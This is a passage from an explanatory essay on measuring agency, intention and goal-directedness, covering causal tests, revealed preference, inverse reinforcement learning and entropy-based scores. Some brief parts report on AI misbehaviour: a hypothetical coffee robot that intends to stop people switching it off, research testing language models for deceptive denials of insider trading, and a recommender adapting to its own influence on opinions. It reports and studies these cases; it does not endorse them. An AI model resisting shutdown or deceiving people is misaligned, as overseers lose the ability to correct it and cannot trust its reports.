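If the real goal is missing from the graph, the procedure labels its direct causes as goals. For example, the mouse may want the cheese only because eating it relieves hunger. An experimenter who includes hunger in the graph can feed the mouse so that its hunger no longer depends on getting the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, the cheese was only an instrumental goal. Without hunger in the graph, the experimenter can't run this test, and the procedure labels the cheese a terminal goal.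 Such experiments partly answer the question Rajcic and Søgaard raised about whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. They can distinguish between the candidates in the graph, but can't show that the graph includes every candidate.

Which variables are labelled decisions depends on the graph in the same way. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if they leave out only the reading.

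*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes looking at how systems process information instead. But on all three graphs, someone would have made the thermometer differently if people measured temperature on another scale.

The procedure also mistakes agents that share one utility, such as a person and a robot, for a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose action affects its goal only through someone else's policy. For example, a teacher may give good essays high marks because she wants students to write well. Her mark can't improve an essay that is already written, but students may write better essays if they expect her to reward good work. The procedure holds the students' policy fixed while testing the teacher's, so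 it doesn't recognise her marking as a decision.

Rajcic and Søgaard add a practical difficulty, using the example of two mice that compete for cheese and watch each other. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the work of calculating these policies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The experimenter could avoid some of this work by observing the policies instead. But they would have to hold one mouse's policy fixed while changing something else, which is much easier with computer programs than with mice.

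### Several agents or one

Some machine learning systems combine two programs, an actor and a critic. The critic scores each possible action, and the actor takes the one with the highest score. The critic's utility increases as its scores get closer to the actual rewards. Suppose action *a* earns a reward of 3 and action *b* a reward of 5. The critic learns to score them 3 and 5, and the actor chooses *b*. If an experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic learns the new scores and the actor switches to *a*. But if they hold the critic's scores fixed while swapping the rewards, the actor still chooses *b*.

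The procedure in *Discovering Agents* therefore finds two agents, one that pursues high scores and one that pursues accurate scores. Neither pursues reward, although the pair clearly adapts to it. The paper suggested that a simpler graph with a single agent would also be accurate, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They counted a simpler graph as a valid summary if it correctly predicts the results of interventions on the detailed graph. In their simpler graph for this example, a single agent chooses the action with the highest reward.

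Any variable counts as a perfectly rational agent if its utility is the same whatever happens, just as every policy is optimal in the "doom" environment. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour responds to at least one change in the other mechanisms. They proved that parts whose policies never respond to anything cannot together form a non-trivial agent, provided the simpler graph keeps every distinction in the information those parts receive.

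Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether countries behave like agents, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. As a baseline, they assumed that pollution would stay at its original level.

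| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% under the first rule and by 89% under the median vote, but increased it by 9% when a random citizen decided. So whether it is useful to say "the country wants less pollution" depends on how the country combines its citizens' preferences. This result comes from a deliberately simple simulation, which assumes that changing citizens' preferences affects only part of a country's utility function.

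The same analysis can reveal influence that a simpler graph omits. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues argued that a recommendation system would have no incentive to change people's opinions if it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But *Discovering Agents* points out that developers usually base such predictions on past behaviour. If people's opinions began to respond differently to recommended articles, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions. This conclusion depends on where the predictions come from, which the original graph did not show.

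### Intended outcomes and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a causal test to separate the outcomes an agent intends from the side effects it only foresees. The agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

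In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurer will pay £20,000 and the garage is worth £5,000 to Bob, so the fire leaves him £15,000 better off. If he were guaranteed the payment without a fire, he would leave the garage alone and be £20,000 better off. He therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, because leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing. Destroying the car was therefore a side effect. This does not excuse Bob, and the law also has a broader concept, indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain.

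An outcome can also be likely without being intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because operating would still be better than withholding surgery even if the patient were guaranteed to die without it.

By this test, a system intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and use the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. If the robot has to stop people from switching it off in order to deliver the coffee, it intends to stop them too. The mouse on the ice intends both to reach the right-hand square and to get the cheese, though only getting the cheese is a terminal goal.

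People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action at least as good. For example, Mr Jones runs a sprinkler that keeps his lawn green and annoys a neighbour he dislikes. Suppose a green lawn is worth 5 to him, the annoyance is worth 1 and the water bill costs 2. Watering is then worth 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. If the lawn would stay green anyway, leaving the sprinkler off would be worth 5. The lawn alone is therefore a sufficient reason to water, and Mr Jones does not intend the annoyance, although he welcomes it.

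If the annoyance is worth 3 instead, watering is worth 6. A guaranteed green lawn is worth 5 and guaranteed annoyance 3, each less than watering, but together they are worth 8, so he intends both. The observer can check this by waiting for a wet week. If Mr Jones still runs the sprinkler while rain keeps the lawn green, the lawn was not his only reason.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. The nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle does not know who the pedestrian is, so he does not intend to kill his uncle in this way. Ward and colleagues proved that, under their definition, agents can intend only outcomes they believe they can influence. Suppose a video service gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, but cannot make this happen. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner implies that the service intends the user to watch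 only when the user falls asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch only when its recommendations are the reason the user watches.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

An observer usually does not know a system's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. The two definitions agree if the system always maximises expected utility and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. For other systems the behavioural test can be too permissive, because anything that changes their behaviour may pass.

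One application is to CoinRun, a video game where the player must collect a coin. Researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, changed course for a nearby coin. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second program intended to get the coin, though they note that checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible.

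They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) developed the same test into benchmarks and found that language models can show consistent intentions.

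The test can go wrong if guaranteeing the outcome also changes the system's other beliefs or its goals. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may also have alerted the model to what the instructions were for, or made avoiding harm more important than being helpful. Such side effects are difficult to avoid when the experimenter can guarantee the outcome only by adding words to a prompt.

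Some definitions require more than a change in behaviour. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program that has learned which actions earn rewards, but has no model of what those actions lead to, arguably lacks the belief. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on *Discovering Agents*, but explicitly requires that the system be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. Natural selection would not meet that requirement, even though it adapts a population to changes in the consequences of behaviour.

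Researchers have also applied causal tests to deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition, so that misleading someone by accident does not count as deception, and assesses intent by asking what outcome an algorithm is designed to cause. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, starts with a machine that tosses one coin to determine whether it announces insider trading and another to determine whether it announces that it will admit to the trading. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not admit it. This output looks deceptive even though the machine did not choose the words for their effect on anyone.

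To test for such an effect in a language model, Shkolnikov compares a false denial of insider trading, which can protect the model's gains, with a false confession, which gains it nothing. If the model favours false reports only when they protect its gains, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to its answer. In experiments with two families of models, some answers looked deceptive even though the mechanism they suggested was absent. In other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer. Even then, the model might be following a goal from its prompt or a strategy from its training data, as a person might read out a misleading script that someone else wrote.

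## Estimating what the system prefers and how strongly it pursues it

Causal tests can show that a mouse's choices depend on getting cheese, but not whether it prefers cheese to nuts or how often it would go the wrong way. To find that out, an observer has to estimate how the system ranks outcomes and how consistently it acts on the ranking. Economists started with the simplest case, a buyer who never makes a mistake.

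### What purchases reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy rather than on assumptions about their utility. In this approach, which economists call revealed preference, a shopper who chooses one basket when they could have afforded another shows that they like the chosen basket at least as much.

Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears in two different weeks. The table shows what two baskets cost each week and which one the shopper bought.

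| Prices per kilo | 1 kg apples, 2 kg pears | 2 kg apples, 1 kg pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples £1, pears £2 | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| Week 2: apples £2, pears £1 | £4 | £5 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the apple-heavy basket and spent the remaining £1 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, that larger basket would have been better than the apple-heavy one. The shopper chose the pear-heavy basket over the larger one, so they must strictly prefer the pear-heavy basket to the apple-heavy one. The same reasoning gives the opposite preference in week 2, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

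The shopper may still be rational, since their tastes may have changed or they may take a high price as a sign of quality. The contradiction also depends on assuming that more fruit is better. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that without an assumption like this, a constant utility function fits any purchases. A shopper who doesn't care what they get might buy anything, just as every policy is optimal in the "doom" environment.

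Contradictions can also run through a longer cycle, in which purchases reveal that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Sydney Afriat showed in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967) that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good if and only if the list contains no such cycle.

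The theorem also provides a way to build the function. Suppose the shopper had instead bought 3 kg of apples and 1 kg of pears in week 1, and 1 kg of apples and 3 kg of pears in week 2, spending £5 each time. Each basket would have cost £7 in the other week, so there is no contradiction. One utility function that fits gives every basket of *a* kilos of apples and *p* kilos of pears the smaller of its two weekly costs:

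U = min(*a* + 2*p*, 2*a* + *p*).

Both purchases have a utility of 5, which is the highest utility the shopper could get with £5 in either week.

But other functions fit the purchases just as well. If we add 1 to the week 1 cost before taking the smaller number, the first basket has a utility of 6 and the second still has 5. If we add 1 to the week 2 cost instead, the second basket has the higher utility. So although the purchases are consistent, they don't show which of the two baskets the shopper prefers. An observer could find out by offering both at the same price.

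In 1973, Afriat also suggested a way to measure how serious a contradiction is. The observer counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. In the first example, the rejected basket cost £4 out of £5, so the contradiction disappears when the fraction falls to 80%. The shopper behaves like someone with a fixed ranking who may waste up to a fifth of their budget.

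### What gambles add

Purchases can show that a shopper prefers one basket to another, but not by how much. Choices between gambles can show how much. For example, Mr Jones was indifferent between a gamble and having a green lawn with a water bill, which set the utility of that outcome at 0.8. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the general result that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, and that their utility function *u* is unique except that we may replace it with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive.

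Completeness and transitivity are two of the axioms. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix each with the same chance of some third outcome.

Mr Jones's utilities for his three outcomes were 1, 0.8 and 0. If we multiply them by 10 and add 5, they become 15, 13 and 5, and he still makes the same choice between any two gambles. If we square them instead, they become 1, 0.64 and 0. The ranking is the same, but he should now prefer the gamble, whose expected utility is still 0.8, to getting the second outcome for certain, which has a utility of 0.64.

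The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we can use these numbers to compare outcomes for one person, but not to tell whether Mr Jones wants a green lawn more than his neighbour does.

Gambles can also expose a poor choice that Afriat's test would pass. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a lottery ticket that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads costs £2, and one that pays £10 on tails costs £1. Someone with £2 buys one heads ticket. A single purchase can't be inconsistent, so some increasing utility function fits it. But two tails tickets would have given the same chance of winning £20 instead of £10, so the purchase makes no sense for someone who knows the coin is fair and just wants more money.

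### When choices vary

Real systems often choose differently in the same situation. A common way to model this is to let the probability of each action rise with its expected utility:

P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions.

The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices favour the better option. The mouse on the ice had an expected utility of 0.70 if it chose right and 0.30 if it chose left. At β = 0 it would choose right half the time, at β = 1 it would do so 60% of the time, and at β = 5, 88% of the time. At β = 20 it would almost never choose left. With a negative β it would favour the worse option.

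Under this rule, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If the difference between the two options were only 0.04 instead of 0.40, a mouse with β = 5 would choose the worse one 45% of the time instead of 12%. In the agents-and-devices calculation, by contrast, an agent had the same error rate everywhere.

Since β multiplies utility, doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An observer therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a mouse is careless and wants cheese very much, or is careful and wants it half as much. The observer has to fix a scale for utility before estimating β.

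Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of model to whole sequences of actions. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a given reward. Abel and colleagues recall a basic difficulty that Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng identified around 2000: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

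In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way round this using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. The observer picks the most random policy that still matches certain averages in the behaviour, to avoid assuming anything beyond the evidence. This leads to the exponential rule above, under which zero reward implies random choices and so no longer explains someone who consistently heads for the same place.

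Suppose a commuter can drive to work on a free road or pay £2 for a toll road. She takes the toll road on 73% of the days when it saves 20 minutes, and on half the days when it saves 10. Let *t* be the utility of saving a minute and *c* the utility of saving a pound, on a scale where β = 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), is about 1, and under the rule it equals the toll road's advantage in utility. Even odds mean no advantage. So

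20*t* − 2*c* = 1 and 10*t* − 2*c* = 0.

The solution is *t* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, which means that she would pay £1 to save five minutes. It also predicts that she will take the toll road on 88% of days when it saves half an hour. But the observer considered only time and money when explaining her driving. If she also dislikes the traffic lights on the free road, the estimated value of her time could include that dislike.

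### How people infer goals

People seem to reason similarly when they watch something move. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three goals marked A, B and C. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

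The researchers' model works out how likely a noisy planner would be to make the observed moves if it had each goal, and then applies Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, suppose that the way to B is two steps shorter through the gap than round the wall, while both ways to A are equally long. If each step costs 1 and β = 0.5, a dot heading for B goes round the wall with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5 × 2)) = 0.27. A dot heading for A does so with probability 0.5. If the two goals seemed equally likely at first, seeing the dot go round makes the probability of A

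0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.27) = 0.65.

Participants drew the same kind of conclusion. When the dot had gone round instead of through the gap, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even if its latest moves fit both goals equally well.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four journeys to the same place and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgments and the predictions of four models.

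| Model | Goal during the journey | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop before the final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A method that used only the dot's latest move did almost as well as one based on planning in the first experiment, because the two gave similar results for most of the animations. It failed in the third experiment, where people who had repeatedly seen the dot make the same detour expected it to do so again from a new starting point, especially if the detour was long. A model with one fixed goal always predicted the direct route, and models in which the goal could change predicted erratic journeys.

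In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5, because it could explain detours only as mistakes. The model that allowed the goal to change did best at β = 2. A system may therefore look careless just because the observer's list of goals is too simple.

Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens and, in the first two experiments, that they moved towards the marked goals, so the results provide little evidence about how people decide whether something has goals at all. The results show that people's judgments resemble the model's, but not that those judgments are right, because the animated dots have no actual goals.

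### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the utility function that best explains a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* asks how well a given utility function predicts that behaviour, compared with guessing at random. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps:

1. Choose the decision to explain and a utility function that the system might be maximising.
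2. Take every level of expected utility that the system could achieve, from the worst to the best, and find the most random policy that achieves each level. In the examples below, these are the policies given by the exponential rule, with β running from minus infinity to infinity.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices. The test is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives them.
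4. Subtract the average logarithm that an observer would get by treating all the available actions as equally likely.

The second step covers every level of competence, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score.

The paper's example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, with cheese on the left or the right. This mouse can tell where the cheese is, there is no ice, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The exponential rule gives

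P(towards the cheese) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β).

At β = ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, this is 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The average logarithm is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Treating both directions as equally likely gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average logarithm is 0 and its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The table gives the results for other mice.

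| Goes towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |

The score measures evidence against random choice, so a mouse that is right four times out of five scores only 0.19. If the mouse went to the cheese on 8 trials out of 10, that record would be about 7 times as likely under the best-fitting policy as under random choice. A record of 10 out of 10 would be 1,024 times as likely. Larger tasks give the system more opportunities to depart from random choice, which raises the maximum score and makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

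Rescaling utility makes no difference. If the utilities are +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1, the best β is a tenth as large, so β times utility is the same as before. Adding a constant to both utilities also makes no difference, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Rescaling would matter if the observer fixed β at 1. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average logarithm would then be −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1 but −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2, so doubling the utilities would make the same mouse look more goal-directed.

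A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. The cheese's location predicts its moves just as well, and they are just as unlikely to be an accident. The paper mentions that we could give such a mouse a negative score. An observer who reports the unsigned score should at least report the sign of β with it, because a mouse that seeks cheese and one that avoids it can both score 0.19.

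A goal that the system can't affect always scores zero. Suppose the mouse gets cheese on half the trials, whichever way it goes. Both directions then have the same expected utility, so for every value of β the exponential rule predicts a 50% chance of each, which is no better than random guessing.

An observer who doesn't know the system's utility function can calculate the score for each function in a class and take the highest. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases to consider: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

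The score often can't separate terminal from instrumental goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a decision and a later outcome are independent once we know some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. The mouse on the ice can't see the cheese, and its choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through which square it reaches. It therefore scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. But the mouse that can see the cheese goes left as often as right, so it scores zero for any goal that mentions only its own position.

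### Tests in CliffWorld

The paper tests the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between the two corners. On 30% of moves, wind blows the agent an extra square upwards. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, the researchers scored policies that moved at random on some share of steps and made the best move on the rest. In another, they scored optimal policies as they enlarged the goal from one square to four, which made it easier to reach. In both, they first scored the policy for the actual reward, then used a neural network to search for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score.

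| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As random moves became more common, both scores fell towards zero. The score for the actual reward fell steeply even with 10% random moves, probably because the exponential rule predicts few mistakes next to a cliff, while these policies made mistakes there as often as anywhere else.

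Enlarging the goal area also lowered the score for the actual reward, apart from a slight rise at the end, even though every policy tested was optimal. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was actually maximising.

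The search found a score of 34.3 for the single-square goal, below the 37.8 for the actual reward. A search with a neural network can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

### What the score depends on

The observer decides which outcomes the utility function may cover. If it may cover the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because the observer can choose a utility function that rewards exactly what that policy does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of scoring a language model on the text it produces. An observer can also leave out the outcome that matters to the system. A mouse that cares only about warmth might score nearly zero for cheese, but that wouldn't show that it has no goals.

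The score compares the goal only with random choice, not with a mechanical explanation. A reflex that always turned the mouse towards the smell of cheese would score 0.69, the same as careful planning. The observer still needs the agents-and-devices calculation or a causal test to tell whether the goal adds anything to a mechanical explanation.

To calculate the score, the observer needs a recording of the system's behaviour and must also be able to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would have achieved. This is possible in a simulation but much harder with a company or a wild animal. Even in a simulation, the calculation may be too slow when there are many variables.

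The score also describes behaviour only under the conditions of the test. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. A score can also stay high after a change that ought to count against the goal. For example, the mouse that heads for the cheese's usual side and ignores the ice always makes the better choice on ordinary ice, and scores 0.69. If the ice starts to reverse its choices, the mouse always makes the worse one and still scores 0.69, with β now at minus infinity. An observer who wants to find out which goals last has to repeat the measurement after changing the actions' effects.

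A low score also doesn't show whether the system is uninterested or just not very capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, reports that a language model in a grid world made fewer optimal moves the further it was from its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. On its scale, random behaviour scores 0 and full use of abilities scores 1.

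Suppose a mouse has a weak sense of smell that lets it pick the correct side only 80% of the time. If it reaches the cheese on 80% of trials, it scores (80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 1, although its maximum entropy score for the cheese's actual location would be 0.19. The drawback of this method is that the observer must measure the mouse's abilities separately.

### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard offer several counterexamples to the maximum entropy measure. In the first, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at finding cheese there, so they argue that random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese, and that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

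The measure gives every policy in this grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour in the grid is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is the right result. A mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that doesn't care about it may behave identically where there is none, so watching them there gives no evidence about either one's preferences. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a mouse has no interest in cheese.

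Rajcic and Søgaard's stone that craves cheese also scores zero, because it can do only one thing and random guessing already predicts that perfectly. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole, so the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. The score is again zero if the goal is just to end up in the black hole, but it could be positive if the goal is to fall in as soon as possible and one direction is quicker. They are right that the answer depends on how the observer describes the outcome, but each description is a different claim about what the mouse wants.

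The measure does not determine how finely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could tell a tennis player who wants to win from one who wants to win within a certain number of minutes. If the player always wins quickly, both goals may predict the same shots and get the same score.

CliffWorld shows that this problem can make another goal score higher than the intended one, not just equally well. The policy that was optimal for a goal of four squares scored 18.9 for that goal, but 35.4 for the best utility function the search found. An observer who assumed that the higher-scoring function better described what the agent was built to do would have described its goal too narrowly. To separate the two goals, the observer could block the nearest squares and see whether an agent that can adapt heads for the others. This works for any two goals with different optimal actions in some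 situation the observer can arrange, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. In small simulated worlds, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether the policy got stuck in the same state, which optimised policies seldom did. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models and could distinguish models trained with feedback on a few words from those trained with feedback on all of them.

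Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the same goal can take very different forms inside different systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect a goal to leave a recognisable mark, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, who looked at the activity of language models rather than their weights and tried to detect a type of training rather than a particular goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse searching for cheese may be looking only for something yellow, so even a perfect map of its brain might include nothing that represents cheese.

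*The Veto Variable* (2026) partly concedes the claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Observers using the measure make their interpretation explicit by stating which goals they consider. A high score shows that the behaviour fits some goal, but not that the system has that goal. Two observers can both calculate 0.19 for the mouse and still disagree about whether cheese was the right outcome to consider.

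Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful when the assumptions behind them hold. But they would rather put several systems together in a realistic simulation and watch what they do, without first deciding what the goals are. This could reveal behaviour that nobody thought to score. The difficulty then is making the simulation resemble the conditions the systems will actually meet. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the way people use these systems keeps changing, so a simulation that is accurate today may not be accurate later.

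## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

In noisy-choice models, mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. But many serious mistakes are systematic and frequent. A chess novice who has not learned how knights move will keep leaving pieces where a knight can take them. An observer who uses such a model to infer her preferences will wrongly conclude that she likes losing pieces.

Suppose a chess player uses her queen to take a pawn, and her opponent's knight takes the queen. Perhaps she wanted to win and did not see the knight. Perhaps she saw it but thought a queen was worth little more than a pawn. She may have been playing a child and wanted to lose. Or perhaps she saw the danger, wanted to win, and put the queen on the wrong square by accident.

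Let *p* be the probability she gave to losing the queen, and *v* what the queen is worth to her in pawns. Taking the pawn gains her 1 and loses her *pv* on average, so the move makes sense to her if *pv* < 1. If *v* = 9, the usual value, she must have thought the chance of losing the queen was below 1 in 9. If *v* = ½, she could have been certain of losing it. If she wants to lose the game, *v* is negative and the move makes sense for any *p*. The observer can't work out both *p* and *v* from this one inequality. Even *v* depends partly on her beliefs, because a queen is only a means to winning, and a novice may not know how useful it is.

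Observing more of her moves narrows the possibilities. If she protects her queen from bishops and rooks but never from knights, she probably doesn't understand knights. But her moves are equally consistent with wanting to lose her queen to a knight and to no other piece. Most people would reject this second explanation, but it is hard to say what justifies rejecting it.

### Fixing belief and desire together

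In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to measure beliefs and desires together from choices between bets. The difficulty is finding a place to start, because the appeal of a bet depends both on the prize and on how likely the person thinks it is. Ramsey started with an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. Suppose the novice prefers theatre tickets to a book, but is indifferent between getting the tickets on heads and the book on tails, and getting them the other way round. If *q* is her probability of heads, and *T* and *B* are the utilities of the tickets and the book, then

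*qT* + (1 − *q*)*B* = *qB* + (1 − *q*)*T*, so (2*q* − 1)(*T* − *B*) = 0.

She prefers one prize to the other, so *q* = ½. The observer has found one of her beliefs without knowing how much she likes either prize.

We can now use the coin to measure her desires, just as we used gambles to measure Mr Jones's. Suppose this gives the tickets a utility of 1, a box of chocolates 0.25 and nothing 0.

We can then use these utilities to measure her other beliefs. Suppose that, before the knight moves, she is indifferent between the chocolates and a promise that she will get the tickets if her opponent takes the queen. This implies that she gives that event a probability of 0.25. Since she took the pawn anyway, *v* must be less than 4, so she underestimated the danger and undervalued her queen.

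Ramsey's method assumes that the person being observed maximises expected utility. If she gives too much weight to small probabilities, the observer will wrongly conclude that she thinks unlikely events are more probable than she does. The method also assumes that she understands the offers as the observer does, and that a prize is worth the same to her whichever event brings it. Ramsey recognised that offering a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure. For example, a novice asked to bet on the safety of her queen will look at the board again and may change her mind.

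Speech adds a third unknown, the meaning of the speaker's words. If the novice says "my queen is safe", she may have a false belief, or she may not know what "safe" means in chess. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson considered how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings without knowing either in advance, a task he called radical interpretation. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes his proposal to start by identifying which sentences the speaker accepts as true. An interpreter can often tell that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means.

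Davidson used the principle of charity, which he developed from the work of W. V. Quine, to infer what sentences mean from which ones a speaker accepts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. If a speaker accepts a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Davidson thought that interpreters must be charitable in this way, because we can recognise a false belief only against a background of true ones. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, replied that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds could not arise, which he thought absurd.

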